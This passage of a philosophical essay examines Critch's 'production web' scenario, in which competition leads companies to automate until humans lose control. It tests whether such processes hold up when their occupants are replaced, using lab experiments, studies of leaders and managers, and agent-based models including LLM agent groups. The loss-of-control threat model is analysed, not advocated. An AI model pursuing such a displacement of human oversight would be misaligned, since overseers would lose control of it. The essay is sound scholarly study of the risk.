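The negative condition requires that people would keep control if competition were weak, but they might not. A monopolist could automate its management to save on salaries, and a government could do the same to strengthen its army. If either is likely, competition is only one of several ways the outcome could happen, and weakening it might just delay the loss of control. Critch's retellings don't address this because competition is strong in all of them.

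Every retelling also describes the companies' real aims as large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for productive business. Someone who thinks AI with the wrong aims caused the disaster could therefore accept every version of the story. To answer that person, Critch would need a version in which the AI systems faithfully serve their owners and people still lose control. Critch begins to develop one in a reply to Paul Christiano, in which directors cancel their check-ins with a well-behaved automated chief executive.

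A second story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* shows the same problem more clearly. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects one. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, teams of people watch the output and have public instructions to retaliate. In both versions, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone, and Critch attributes this to deterring threats with threats. But the human teams in the story follow their instructions. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. If the possible replacements include people like Petrov, the outcome might depend on who is on duty.

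Calling a process "agent-agnostic" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies which replacements of its occupants the term covers. A process is agent-agnostic over a given range of occupants if, for every combination of them, the outcome occurs when the structural condition is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. Few social processes are that regular, so in practice researchers would ask how much the condition changes the chance of the outcome, and how much replacing the occupants changes it.

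Much depends on the range, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company loses some sales to faster rivals because it requires human approval for its deals. Directors differ in how large a loss they will accept before they drop the requirement.

| Sales lost by keeping human approval | Directors accept losses of 3 to 8 percent | Directors accept losses of 0 to 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (strong competition) | Every company drops it | Depends on the directors |
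| 5 percent | Depends on the directors | Depends on the directors |
| 2 percent (weak competition) | Every company keeps it | Depends on the directors |

With the directors in the middle column, a change from weak to strong competition ends human approval everywhere, and we can explain this without knowing who runs which company. With the more varied directors in the last column, the same change has a less certain effect. So whether the process is agent-agnostic is an empirical question about the people and companies that might realistically take part.

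The number of occupants who change at once also matters. In Critch's informal account, treating such a process as an agent would mean, among other things, that it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of the agents it runs on. In the committee, replacing any one of the 60 opponents does not change the result, but replacing 11 of them with supporters reverses it. Similarly, a process can survive the reform of any single company but end if enough companies change together.

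### Positions that leave little choice

In 1994, Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave a reason to expect a wide range of replacements in some settings. They thought rational choice theory, which explains behavior as the pursuit of preferences, often works better as a theory of positions, because a social scientist can work out an agent's interests from its position and what it must do to keep that position. Most philosophers took the theory to be about what goes on in people's heads.

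*Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarizes their examples. Economists predict that firms will seek profit, although one owner may want a yacht and another may want to leave the business to her children. Political parties that compete for office are much more predictable than the people who vote for them. The political scientist James Scott found that peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk. They plant a reliable crop instead of one that yields more on average but fails some years. Surveys of what each peasant or owner believes could lead to the same generalizations, but would not show that other people in those positions would have acted the same way.

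Satz and Ferejohn thought the theory was "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained." A voter loses almost nothing by voting for a hopeless candidate, so we can infer little from her position about what she will do. Their view supports Gilbert's definition of "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, but only for roles in which people are penalized for mistakes.

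In the production web, a company's position explains the behavior of some companies better than others. A supplier with thin profits and impatient customers may have to automate or close. A company with a long lead and large profits could afford slow, careful supervision for years, so its choices depend more on who runs it. Position therefore explains least about the richest and most advanced companies, even though their decisions may affect how much pressure other companies face.

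### Why a pattern lasts

In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit separates three things a social scientist might want to explain about a pattern: how it arose, what keeps it going from day to day, and why it would survive a disturbance. He calls the last of these resilience.

He illustrates the difference with a ball rolling in a straight line between posts. As long as nothing disturbs the ball, it never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it started rolling or why it is still going straight. But if a gust of wind pushed it sideways, the posts would send it back, so they explain why it would stay on course in many situations that haven't happened.

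Pettit thinks self-interest often works like the posts. He doubts that people usually consider their own advantage when they help a friend, vote or return a call. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1* (Ferejohn 2003) discusses an earlier book in which Pettit had argued that a genuine causal explanation of an action must follow the person's actual reasoning. Most of the time people do what their culture expects of them, but if this starts to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they begin to calculate. Self-interest can therefore explain why a custom is resilient even if no one following it is thinking of their own interests.

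One of his examples is harsh criminal sentencing, which he explains by five regularities:

1. The media publicize any outrageous crime.
2. The public reacts with outrage.
3. Politicians who don't appear to share the outrage risk losing the next election.
4. The only effective way to show it in a headline or a short television clip is to call for harsher penalties.
5. After any reduction in penalties, an outrageous crime of that kind will occur sooner or later, even if there is less crime overall.

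If a government believes the research and shortens sentences, the harsh penalties will therefore return. This happens even if the journalists, voters and politicians change in the meantime, so the process is very nearly a RAAP. The example also shows why the range matters. Finland cut its imprisonment rate by more than half between the 1960s and the 1990s, partly because its politicians left sentencing policy largely to experts. Pettit limits his claim to "a society like ours", and Finland may have differed in the relevant way.

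Critch's claim is also mainly about resilience. The production web begins when researchers publish an algorithm, and Critch doesn't try to explain why they found it. The retellings show the economy reaching the same end by different routes, as the ball would in different winds. Critch wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust." Unlike Pettit's posts, competition also drives the process forward, since companies lose customers to faster rivals every day. This makes Critch's claim easier to check, because researchers can see what happens to slow companies now, whereas a standby cause may leave no trace until something goes wrong.

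Pettit's alarm bells suggest why directors in Critch's story might change their behavior. They might supervise their software for years out of duty or habit, without considering the cost, and then stop once rivals became fast enough to threaten the company. Their sincerity in the earlier years would be poor evidence of whether they would keep supervising under that threat. The size of the loss that would make them reconsider would be better evidence.

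Pettit also describes a case where there may be nothing to restore a pattern once it is disturbed. Some sociologists explained unequal pay and status by saying that inequality attracts people to important but unpleasant jobs. If inequality declined and those jobs went unfilled, everyone might notice the loss, but no individual could restore the old arrangement. Pettit concludes that the need to fill these jobs makes inequality resilient only if a government or something like it would step in to restore it.

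For the production web, this means asking who would put automation back on course after a disturbance. If one company slows down, its customers put automation back on course by leaving, each for its own benefit. If all companies slowed down under an enforced treaty, automation would get back on course only if a company broke the treaty and got away with it. The process could be very resilient to the first disturbance and much less so to the second.

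### Objections to the reconciliation

List and Spiekermann's argument depends on how they define a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such defenses in general. One could instead say that a cause must produce its effect, as a ball breaks a window. On that view, the 60 members who voted against the proposal caused its defeat, and "the majority" is only a way of counting them. But for anyone who wants to change an outcome, knowing what would make a difference is more useful than knowing who produced it.

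An individualist can also accept List and Spiekermann's definition and still disagree with them. "More than half of the members voted no" is a statement about individuals, and it meets both conditions without naming any member. Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio maintain in *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism*, a discussion with Daniel Little, that individualists never meant to exclude social properties from their explanations. If they are right, List and Spiekermann have refuted a view that few social scientists hold.

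There may also be no single level at which individuals are found. Van Bouwel endorses the philosopher Petri Ylikoski's argument that what counts as the lower level depends on what one is trying to explain. Critch counts companies among the agents, whereas a sociologist would treat a company as a social structure and its directors as the individuals. "Faster companies took its customers" therefore explains the outcome by agents in Critch's terms and by structure in the sociologist's. Anyone making a claim about replaceability has to specify whether it concerns companies, the people in them or the software they use, because some of these may be replaceable when others are not.

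The better explanation may also depend on the purpose. Frank Jackson and Pettit considered a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. A detailed explanation identifies the people who lost their jobs and turned to crime. The social explanation adds that if those people had kept their jobs, others would have lost theirs and done much the same. A judge needs the first explanation, and a finance minister deciding whether to create jobs needs the second. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel criticized Jackson and Pettit for neglecting such practical purposes.

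### Predicting when robustness will end

The strongest reason to demand mechanisms is that every robust process is robust only up to a point. Pettit says that slaveholders' economic interests explain why American slavery was so resilient that its opponents caused only temporary crises until the Civil War. Someone who knew only that slavery had survived every earlier challenge could not have predicted that the war would end it.

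Economists had a similar experience in the 1970s. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments accepted more inflation in the hope of more jobs. Then people came to expect the inflation, and unemployment rose along with it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such regularities are a poor guide to policy unless policymakers know how people will respond to the policy.

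Holists reply that this demand is too strong. They point out that we can accept that a ball broke a window without knowing the atomic physics, and that if every explanation needed an underlying mechanism, the mechanism would need one too. Van Bouwel adds that detail can mislead, because an account of how one group brought about an outcome can suggest a way to prevent it without showing whether another group would then have brought it about.

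In the discussion with Bulle and Di Iorio, Little says he has moved toward the holists on whether explanations must name agents. In 1986 he required social explanations to include an account of how individuals produce the outcome. He later decided that researchers only need to be confident that one exists. If a certain way of organizing tax collection leads to corruption wherever governments try it, researchers can cite it as a cause of corruption without describing each collector's motives. He compares this with explaining a bridge's collapse by the properties of its steel, which engineers don't have to derive from fundamental physics. But he also thinks that stable regularities are hard to find among the largest social structures, and that "competition leads to automation" is about the largest in scale that researchers can expect.

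Little's example of steel also shows where this approach fails. During the Second World War, some American Liberty ships cracked in cold seas, a few of them right through. Engineers had relied on steel that was tough at ordinary temperatures. The metallurgist Constance Tipper showed that it turned brittle in the cold, which engineers could discover only by studying the material itself. The regularity they had relied on was real, but it had a limit they had not encountered in warmer conditions.

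Finding the limits of the production web similarly requires more specific facts than "competitive pressure." These include how much business a supervised company loses, how many developers supply the software, and whether buyers would pay more to deal with a person. Most of these are facts about companies and markets, so an individualist who insisted on tracing every decision to a director's beliefs would be asking for more than is needed to predict those limits.

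## Do outcomes change when the occupants change?

Researchers can test whether occupants are interchangeable by observing what happens when one person takes over from another. Psychologists have replaced the members of small groups one by one, and economists have studied countries and companies whose leaders died, fell ill or moved to another job.

### A false judgment passed on to strangers

In a dark room, a small light that isn't moving seems to drift. People can't tell how far, so they pay attention to what others report. In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to start a false tradition. They formed groups of two to four people, in which up to three members secretly worked for the experimenters. These planted members said the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people who hadn't heard them estimated about 4 inches. After each round of judgments,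 one member left and a newcomer joined, until all the planted members had gone.

The newcomers gave inflated estimates too, and passed them on to people who had never met a planted member. Baum, Richerson and colleagues report in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* that the exaggeration lasted for several "generations," or replacements, after the last planted member left. But it shrank quickly, because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already in the group. Having more planted members made little clear difference, though Jacobs and Campbell had thought their strongest conditions might produce a tradition that didn't fade.

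MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted members' estimates in the original experiment had been too extreme and too uniform to last. They repeated it with groups of four, in which three planted members gave estimates centered on either 12 or 18 inches. The other members were high school students. The table starts with the first generation with no planted members.

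| Generation | Started at 12 inches: average estimate | Still within 9–15 inches | Started at 18 inches: average estimate | Still within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 65% | 7.6 | 2% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

By the fourth generation, nobody in the room had sat with a planted member. Yet in the groups that started at 12 inches, almost three quarters of the judgments were still in the range the planted members had used. Groups that never had planted members averaged 6 inches at first and 4.6 in their eighth generation, so all the groups were slowly converging. With only two groups of each kind, the exact speeds of convergence are uncertain.

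A tradition can therefore survive a complete change of members and still depend on who founded it. If researchers had stopped after four generations, they would have found stable groups of strangers whose estimates were more than twice those of groups without planted members. But the later convergence suggests that the outcome would eventually be much the same whoever started the group.

Some traditions don't fade. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan in which three people, who weren't allowed to communicate, each had to pick a number so that the three added up to a target. Groups that had learned a complicated method dropped it for an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that had learned an easy method kept it for all eleven generations, although other methods were just as easy. As with typewriter keyboards, an arbitrary choice lasted when the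 alternatives were about equally good.

### Payoffs and offices

Baum and colleagues tested what happens when a group's choices affect its earnings. Groups of four students chose between anagrams on red cards and on blue cards, and every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. A solved red anagram earned each member 10 cents. A blue one earned 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8 with a two-minute wait and 6 with a three-minute wait.

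With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute wait, most groups preferred red, but two later swung toward blue. With the one-minute wait, the difference in pay was larger than with the two-minute wait, but the groups leaned only slightly toward blue and kept changing their minds, perhaps because the students disliked waiting. The largest difference in pay did produce the most uniform behavior, as Satz and Ferejohn's view of positions would predict.

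An office can also make people behave alike, without any payment. In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, but told some participants to think of it as an organization or an office, where people come and go but the work continues (Kashima 2014, *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*). Under these instructions, the inflated estimates passed to newcomers more faithfully and lasted longer than in a plain repeat of the original.

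In a later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization*, Zucker (1987) argued that practices with this official quality pass easily to newcomers and last a long time without further justification. She thought that punishing people for departing from a practice tends to weaken it, because punishment implies that there are attractive alternatives. She also listed a competing interpretation of her results, that some participants may have had more information than others. Newcomers could reasonably have assumed that an officeholder knew more about the light than they did.

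Competition, in Critch's account, penalizes companies that behave differently, which is the mechanism Zucker thought was weaker. People may drop a practice they have never questioned once someone shows them an alternative, but a manager who keeps losing customers already knows the alternative.

### Leaders who died in office

Outside the laboratory, it's hard to tell whether a new leader changed the economy or came to power because it was already changing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data on growth.

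Some of the changes were large. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterward. But the country's civil war also ended a few years after his death, and any single case could be a coincidence.

Jones and Olken therefore compared average growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it. Across all the deaths the average change was almost zero, as one would expect if bad leaders followed good ones about as often as the reverse. If leaders matter, however, the changes should be unusually large in both directions. The test statistic J divides the observed spread of these changes by the spread that ordinary ups and downs would produce. Its expected value is:

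J = 1 + T × θ² × (1 − ρ) / σ²

- T is the number of years in each period, here 5.
- θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average.
- ρ is the correlation in quality between a leader and the successor.
- σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points.

Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31. If successors resemble their predecessors only by chance (ρ = 0), θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect. If leaders didn't matter, a spread this large would occur about 6 percent of the time by one of their tests and 2 percent by the other.

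The effect was concentrated in autocracies. For the 29 autocrats J was 1.62, which implies a θ of 2.1 percentage points, while for the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among the autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the fifteen whose countries had them. They concluded that their results were closest to Weber's view, in which individuals can matter a great deal where institutions don't constrain them.

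These groups are small, though, and the gap between autocracies and democracies could be partly due to chance. The poorest countries also showed no clear effect, even under autocrats. Jones and Olken suggest that a leader whose state barely functions may be unable to change much, in which case weak institutions can limit leaders as well as free them.

A country's leaders might also be interchangeable for one outcome but not for another. Inflation changed noticeably after autocrats died. The study found no such change in the frequency of wars, but wars are rare enough that it could have missed an effect.

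The formula also shows why finding no effect is hard to interpret. Suppose a better leader adds 1.5 points to growth, but successors closely resemble their predecessors, with a ρ of 0.9. J would then be only 1.03, which 57 deaths are too few to distinguish from chance. In a democracy, the successor is often a deputy from the same party. Finding no effect could therefore mean that courts and parliaments constrain whoever is in office, or that parties keep choosing similar people. In the second case, an outsider who won the office could still change a great deal.

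In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) point out another limit of the method. It can show that leaders matter for growth in general, but it provides little evidence of how much any particular leader contributed.

### Managers who moved, fell ill or died

In a similar study of companies in 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American firms, and asked whether they behaved similarly at each one. Some managers tended to buy other companies wherever they worked, while others tended to borrow less or cut costs. A manager's identity helped to predict these decisions and the firm's profitability, even after accounting for lasting differences between firms.

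But companies don't hire managers at random. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a manager known for cutting them, and the cuts may then seem to be the manager's doing. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce found in 2013 that when chief executives left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, their firms' policies changed no more than usual. Larger changes followed when boards had pushed the executive out. They also found that the usual statistical test for managers' personal styles tends to detect them even when researchers assign managers to firms at random.

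Their result suggests that a company's direction often depends on the board as well as on the executive it appoints. It doesn't prove that executives are interchangeable, because a board that was happy with the last one may choose someone similar.

In a 2020 study of Danish companies, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon looked at a different kind of interruption and found that profitability fell when chief executives spent time in the hospital. The effect was larger for younger executives, in growing companies and in family-controlled companies. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect. This is good evidence that companies need someone in the job, but it doesn't show that they need that particular person. Profitability could fall while the job is left undone even if another executive would do it equally well.

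Founders may be harder to replace. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large and lasting damage to their firms. A new firm may depend on contacts and skills that its founder hasn't yet passed on, much as a charismatic movement depends on its leader until followers have attached the leader's authority to an office.

Constraints on leaders seem to matter in business as they do in politics. Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick reported in 2007 that differences between chief executives explained more of the variation in company performance in the United States than in Germany or Japan, where executives have less freedom to act alone. Such studies can overstate the role of executives, because a few lucky years under one person look like talent. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that luck could account for much of the effect earlier studies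 had attributed to American executives. But luck alone wouldn't easily explain why the effect was larger in the United States than in Germany or Japan.

People are therefore replaceable to different degrees. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, similarly criticized research on institutions for usually treating a practice as either institutionalized or not, even though Zucker's experiment had compared different levels. Researchers could measure replaceability by how much an outcome varies between occupants of a role, and how much that variation shrinks when the constraints on the role tighten.

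The constraints in these studies of leaders and managers are mostly parties, legislatures and boards, whereas Critch's argument depends on competition. A closer test would compare industries where customers can easily switch suppliers with industries where they can't, and look at what happens in each after chief executives die. If Critch is right, the choice of successor should make less difference where customers can easily switch.

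### Replacing one person and replacing everyone

The people who remain after a replacement can train the newcomer, correct mistakes and take over some of the work. If everyone leaves at once, nobody can do this. A small effect from replacing one person is therefore weak evidence about the effect of replacing everyone.

In MacNeil and Sherif's groups that started at 12 inches, all four members were replaced, one at a time, between the first generation without planted members and the fifth. The average estimate fell from 11.2 inches to 9.9. But four students who started together, with nobody to learn from, averaged 6 inches, so replacing all four members at once would probably have lowered the estimate by about 5 inches instead of 1.3.

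Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Iraq in May 2003, when the American-led occupation removed senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Weber thought that an invading army needed to replace only the top officials, but Iraq's ministries lost many of their experienced staff. Some former soldiers joined the insurgency. War and looting had already damaged the state, so the dismissals weren't the only cause of what followed. Still, studying how ministries coped when single officials retired would have been little help in predicting the effects of dismissing so many at once.

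Markets can hide the effect of a replacement too, since customers who find one company too slow can go to its rivals. Markets can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose a talented manager raises a company's profits by winning customers from its rivals. A study of that company would find that the manager matters a great deal. But if every company hired an equally talented manager, the companies might only take customers from one another, and the industry's total sales could stay the same.

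Researchers can't rerun an economy with all its occupants replaced, so they often use simulations to study whether outcomes would change. The same question arises when companies automate. If software takes over one manager's job, the manager's colleagues will probably notice when it makes a strange decision. If software held every job, those colleagues would no longer be there to notice, so a successful trial with one manager is weak evidence of how the company would behave.

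## What agent-based models show about when the agents matter

An agent-based model simulates many agents that each follow a simple rule, to see what pattern results. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) compares the idea to a flock of starlings, which moves as one although no bird leads and each responds only to its neighbors. In a model, unlike in a real economy, a researcher can replace every agent and start again from the same conditions. But a model can only show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern. Other rules might produce it too, and one of those may be the real cause.

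### Schelling's line

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) asked how segregated neighborhoods could become if nobody planned it. His first model places 70 people, half of them stars and half zeros, in random order along a line. Each person counts the four nearest people on each side as neighbors and wants at least half of these eight to be of the same kind. Starting from the left, each dissatisfied person in turn moves to the nearest spot that meets this demand.

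At the start, 26 people were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, but the line had separated into six blocks of between 6 and 16 people. On average, 81.5 percent of a person's neighbors were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbors of the other kind. A line in which stars and zeros alternated would also have satisfied everyone. The separation went further than anyone required because each person who moved made the old neighborhood less comfortable for others of the same kind and the new one more attractive to them.

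Schelling also used a board of 13 by 16 squares, on which the neighbors are the people on the eight surrounding squares.

| What each person on the board wants | Average share of neighbors of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the random starting position) | about 50 percent |
| About a third of neighbors of the same kind | under 60 percent |
| At least half of the same kind | 80 to 83 percent |
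| Three of the same kind, and any number of others | just over 75 percent |

The order in which people moved affected where the clusters formed, but had much less effect on the general pattern. So the process is agent-agnostic over people who want at least half of their neighbors to be like them, but not over a range that includes people who would accept a third. The people in the last row of the table don't mind the other group and only want some neighbors of their own kind, yet they separate almost as much, so an observer who saw only the final board couldn't tell what its residents had wanted.

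In another run, one group was much less demanding than the other but still ended up nearly as separated, because whenever a white person has a black neighbor, that black person also has a white neighbor.

Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and differences in income, and he didn't claim that his mechanism mattered more than they did. The web page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American segregation. American lenders refused mortgages in black districts, and white owners signed agreements not to sell to black buyers. The fact that an unplanned process could have produced an outcome is not evidence that nobody planned it. The same applies to the production web, where a company might lobby for rules that later look like impersonal pressure.

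### How much chance does segregation survive?

In Schelling's model, people are equally happy with any neighborhood where at least half of the residents are like them. Bruch and Mare suspected that real people care about smaller differences. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), they built a much larger model, with 250,000 homes, and reported that high segregation occurred only if people had a strict threshold like Schelling's. If every small increase in a person's own group made a neighborhood slightly more attractive, the city became integrated. If so, segregation depends on a fine detail of how people choose where to live.

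The paper won three prizes before van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to reproduce it. They wrote the program twice, with different programmers and programming languages, and both versions contradicted the published result. The disagreement turned on this formula for a person's chance of moving to home j:

chance of choosing j = e^(β × F(x_j)) / the sum of e^(β × F(x_k)) over all available homes k

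- x is the share of the person's own group in the neighborhood.
- F(x) is how desirable that makes the home. With a threshold preference, F is 1 if x is at least half and 0 otherwise. With a linear preference, F is simply x.
- β is the strength of the preference relative to chance. At 0 people move at random, and at very high values they always choose the most desirable home.

Suppose only two homes are available. The formula gives these chances:

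| Preference | Chooses a 60 percent own-group area over a 40 percent one | Chooses a 90 percent area over a 60 percent one |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, β = 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Linear, β = 1 | 55% | 57% |
| Threshold, β = 5 | 99% | 50% |
| Linear, β = 5 | 73% | 82% |

At β = 1, people with linear preferences choose almost at random. Bruch and Mare found integration at that value and wrongly reported that it continued at much higher values.

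A version with two neighborhoods shows why the strength of the preference, β, matters. Everyone starts out living only among their own group, has a linear preference and chooses again each round. With β at 1, the share of people living in their group's original neighborhood falls from 100 percent to 73, then 61, then 56, and ends at 50. A few people move by chance, which makes the other neighborhood slightly less unattractive to the rest of their group, so more follow. With β at 3, the share falls to 95, then 94, then 93 percent and stays there. People still move by chance, but the preference is strong enough to keep those moves from accumulating. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculated that the switch between these two outcomes comes at β = 2.

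Bruch and Mare (2008) admitted an error in their code in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* and withdrew the claim that only thresholds lead to high segregation, but they still thought the shape of preferences mattered. Thresholds produce more segregation when β is below about 5. Above that, both kinds of preference lead to high segregation, though linear ones do so faster. Their critics had found that strong linear preferences also lead to more segregation in the end, but Bruch and Mare showed that this was because the critics had stopped the simulation after a million steps, before the threshold version caught up.

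The two sides also disagreed about people who want diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated a population whose favorite neighborhood was exactly half and half, and it segregated if the preference was strong. Bruch and Mare replied that such a preference is too sharply peaked to be realistic, because a single newcomer makes a perfectly mixed area less appealing. Black residents in a 1992 survey of Detroit were fairly content with a wide range of mixed neighborhoods. The simulated city became highly segregated when black and white residents each had the preferences their own group had reported. When both groups had the black residents' preferences, segregation almost disappeared, and only about a tenth of either group would have had to move to give every area the same mix.

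So segregation in the model is robust to changes in the exact shape of agents' strong preferences for their own group, but not to replacing them with agents who broadly tolerate mixed areas. Chance is also relevant to Critch's story. If automation saves a company only a little, and managers respond to small savings inconsistently, their decisions to keep people in charge might accumulate instead of dying out. The direction of the pressure alone isn't enough to predict which would happen.

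### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time and a trade occurs whenever a bid meets an asking price. The programs' only restriction, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, was that no buyer could pay more than the goods were worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost.

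These programs were close to 100 percent efficient, meaning they captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

An invented market with three buyers and three sellers shows how random bids can do so well. The buyers value the goods at 10, 8 and 4 dollars, and the sellers' costs are 2, 5 and 9 dollars. The total gain is largest, at 11 dollars, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If all six traded, it would be only 6 dollars, or 55 percent of the maximum. The restriction against trading at a loss makes this unlikely, because the 4-dollar buyer can deal only with the 2-dollar seller, at a price between 2 and 4 dollars, and the 9-dollar seller can deal only with the 10-dollar buyer, at a price between 9 and 10 dollars. Random offers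 seldom fall in those narrow ranges before the better trades have happened.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the restriction is part of the agents' behavior, not a rule of the market. The people running an exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but they don't know what the goods are worth to her. The programs themselves refused trades that would lose them money, and programs that didn't do this failed to reach efficient outcomes in the same auction. That seems right, and it reverses part of the lesson, because Gode and Sunder had kept the market the same and changed the agents, and the result changed. Efficiency in this auction is agent-agnostic over traders who avoid losses, however little else they can do, but not over all traders.

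Prices depended on the traders even more. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for a program that learned in a simple way from past offers. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the random programs' average price can also be wrong when supply and demand have different shapes. Suppose many sellers can each supply a good for 2 dollars, and fewer buyers value it at 10. Competition among the sellers should bring the price down to about 2, but random traders keep agreeing on prices well above that. Cliff and Bruten's own programs, which learned in an elementary way, came much closer to the human results.

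More intelligence doesn't always help, though. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that smart traders made the market less efficient when they could quote any price. Small features of the market matter too. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that Gode and Sunder's results depended on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's procedure.

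A model of random trading can describe some features of a real market. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) compared a model of random orders with data on 11 stocks traded in London. The model explained 96 percent of the variation across stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Sunder (2022) argues in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

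In the invented market, the total gain from the two good trades is 11 dollars at any price. Buyers get 7 of those dollars at a price of 5.50, but only 3 at 7.50. A market can therefore be agent-agnostic in how much it produces but not in who benefits, and in the production web, what happens to humans depends on who benefits.

### Groups of language models

Researchers now also build simulations in which a language model makes each agent's decisions. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) describes these agents as role-players, each with a written persona that defines its role. A researcher can easily separate a role from its occupant by keeping the persona and changing the model.

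In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested four language models under the same rules. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each name a letter from a list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five interactions but don't know that they belong to a group. With all four models, the whole group came to use a single letter, and with three of them it did so within 15 rounds.

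Which letter won depended on the model, sometimes in ways that testing a single agent would have missed. When the only choices were Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M 51 percent of the time, which is no real preference. But an agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 percent of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. This gave M an advantage that grew as the agents interacted.

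Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always named the other letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. In an earlier experiment with people, about 25 percent had been enough. With Llama 3, one such agent in a group of 48 could be enough, whereas with Llama 2 it could take 67 percent of the group. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. The Llama 3 groups were larger than the Llama 2 groups and their agents had shorter memories, so the models may not account for the whole difference. All four models formed conventions, but how well a convention survived a disturbance seemed to depend heavily on the model.

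In other games, even the general outcome depends on the model. In Vallinder and Hughes's giving game, groups running on one model became generous and groups running on another did not. Also in 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues let groups of agents fish in a shared lake that recovers only if they leave enough fish. Groups running on most models emptied the lake, and even those running on the most successful model kept it stocked in fewer than 54 percent of runs. A shared lake is closer to Critch's story than a naming game is, because each agent gains by taking more while the group loses.

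### A simulated social network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, whose personas they based on an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow each other. About 92 percent of follows linked users with the same political affiliation, and the most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers. Strongly partisan users attracted slightly more attention than others. Larooij and Törnberg used GPT-4o-mini for the main runs, but two other models produced the same general patterns.

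They then tried six reforms. Showing strangers' posts chronologically rather than by popularity reduced the largest follower count from 203 to 56, but it strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning reduced the share of follows within the same party only from 92 to 87 percent. The other reforms had smaller effects or none. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems come from the basic architecture of social media and would arise even without recommendation algorithms.

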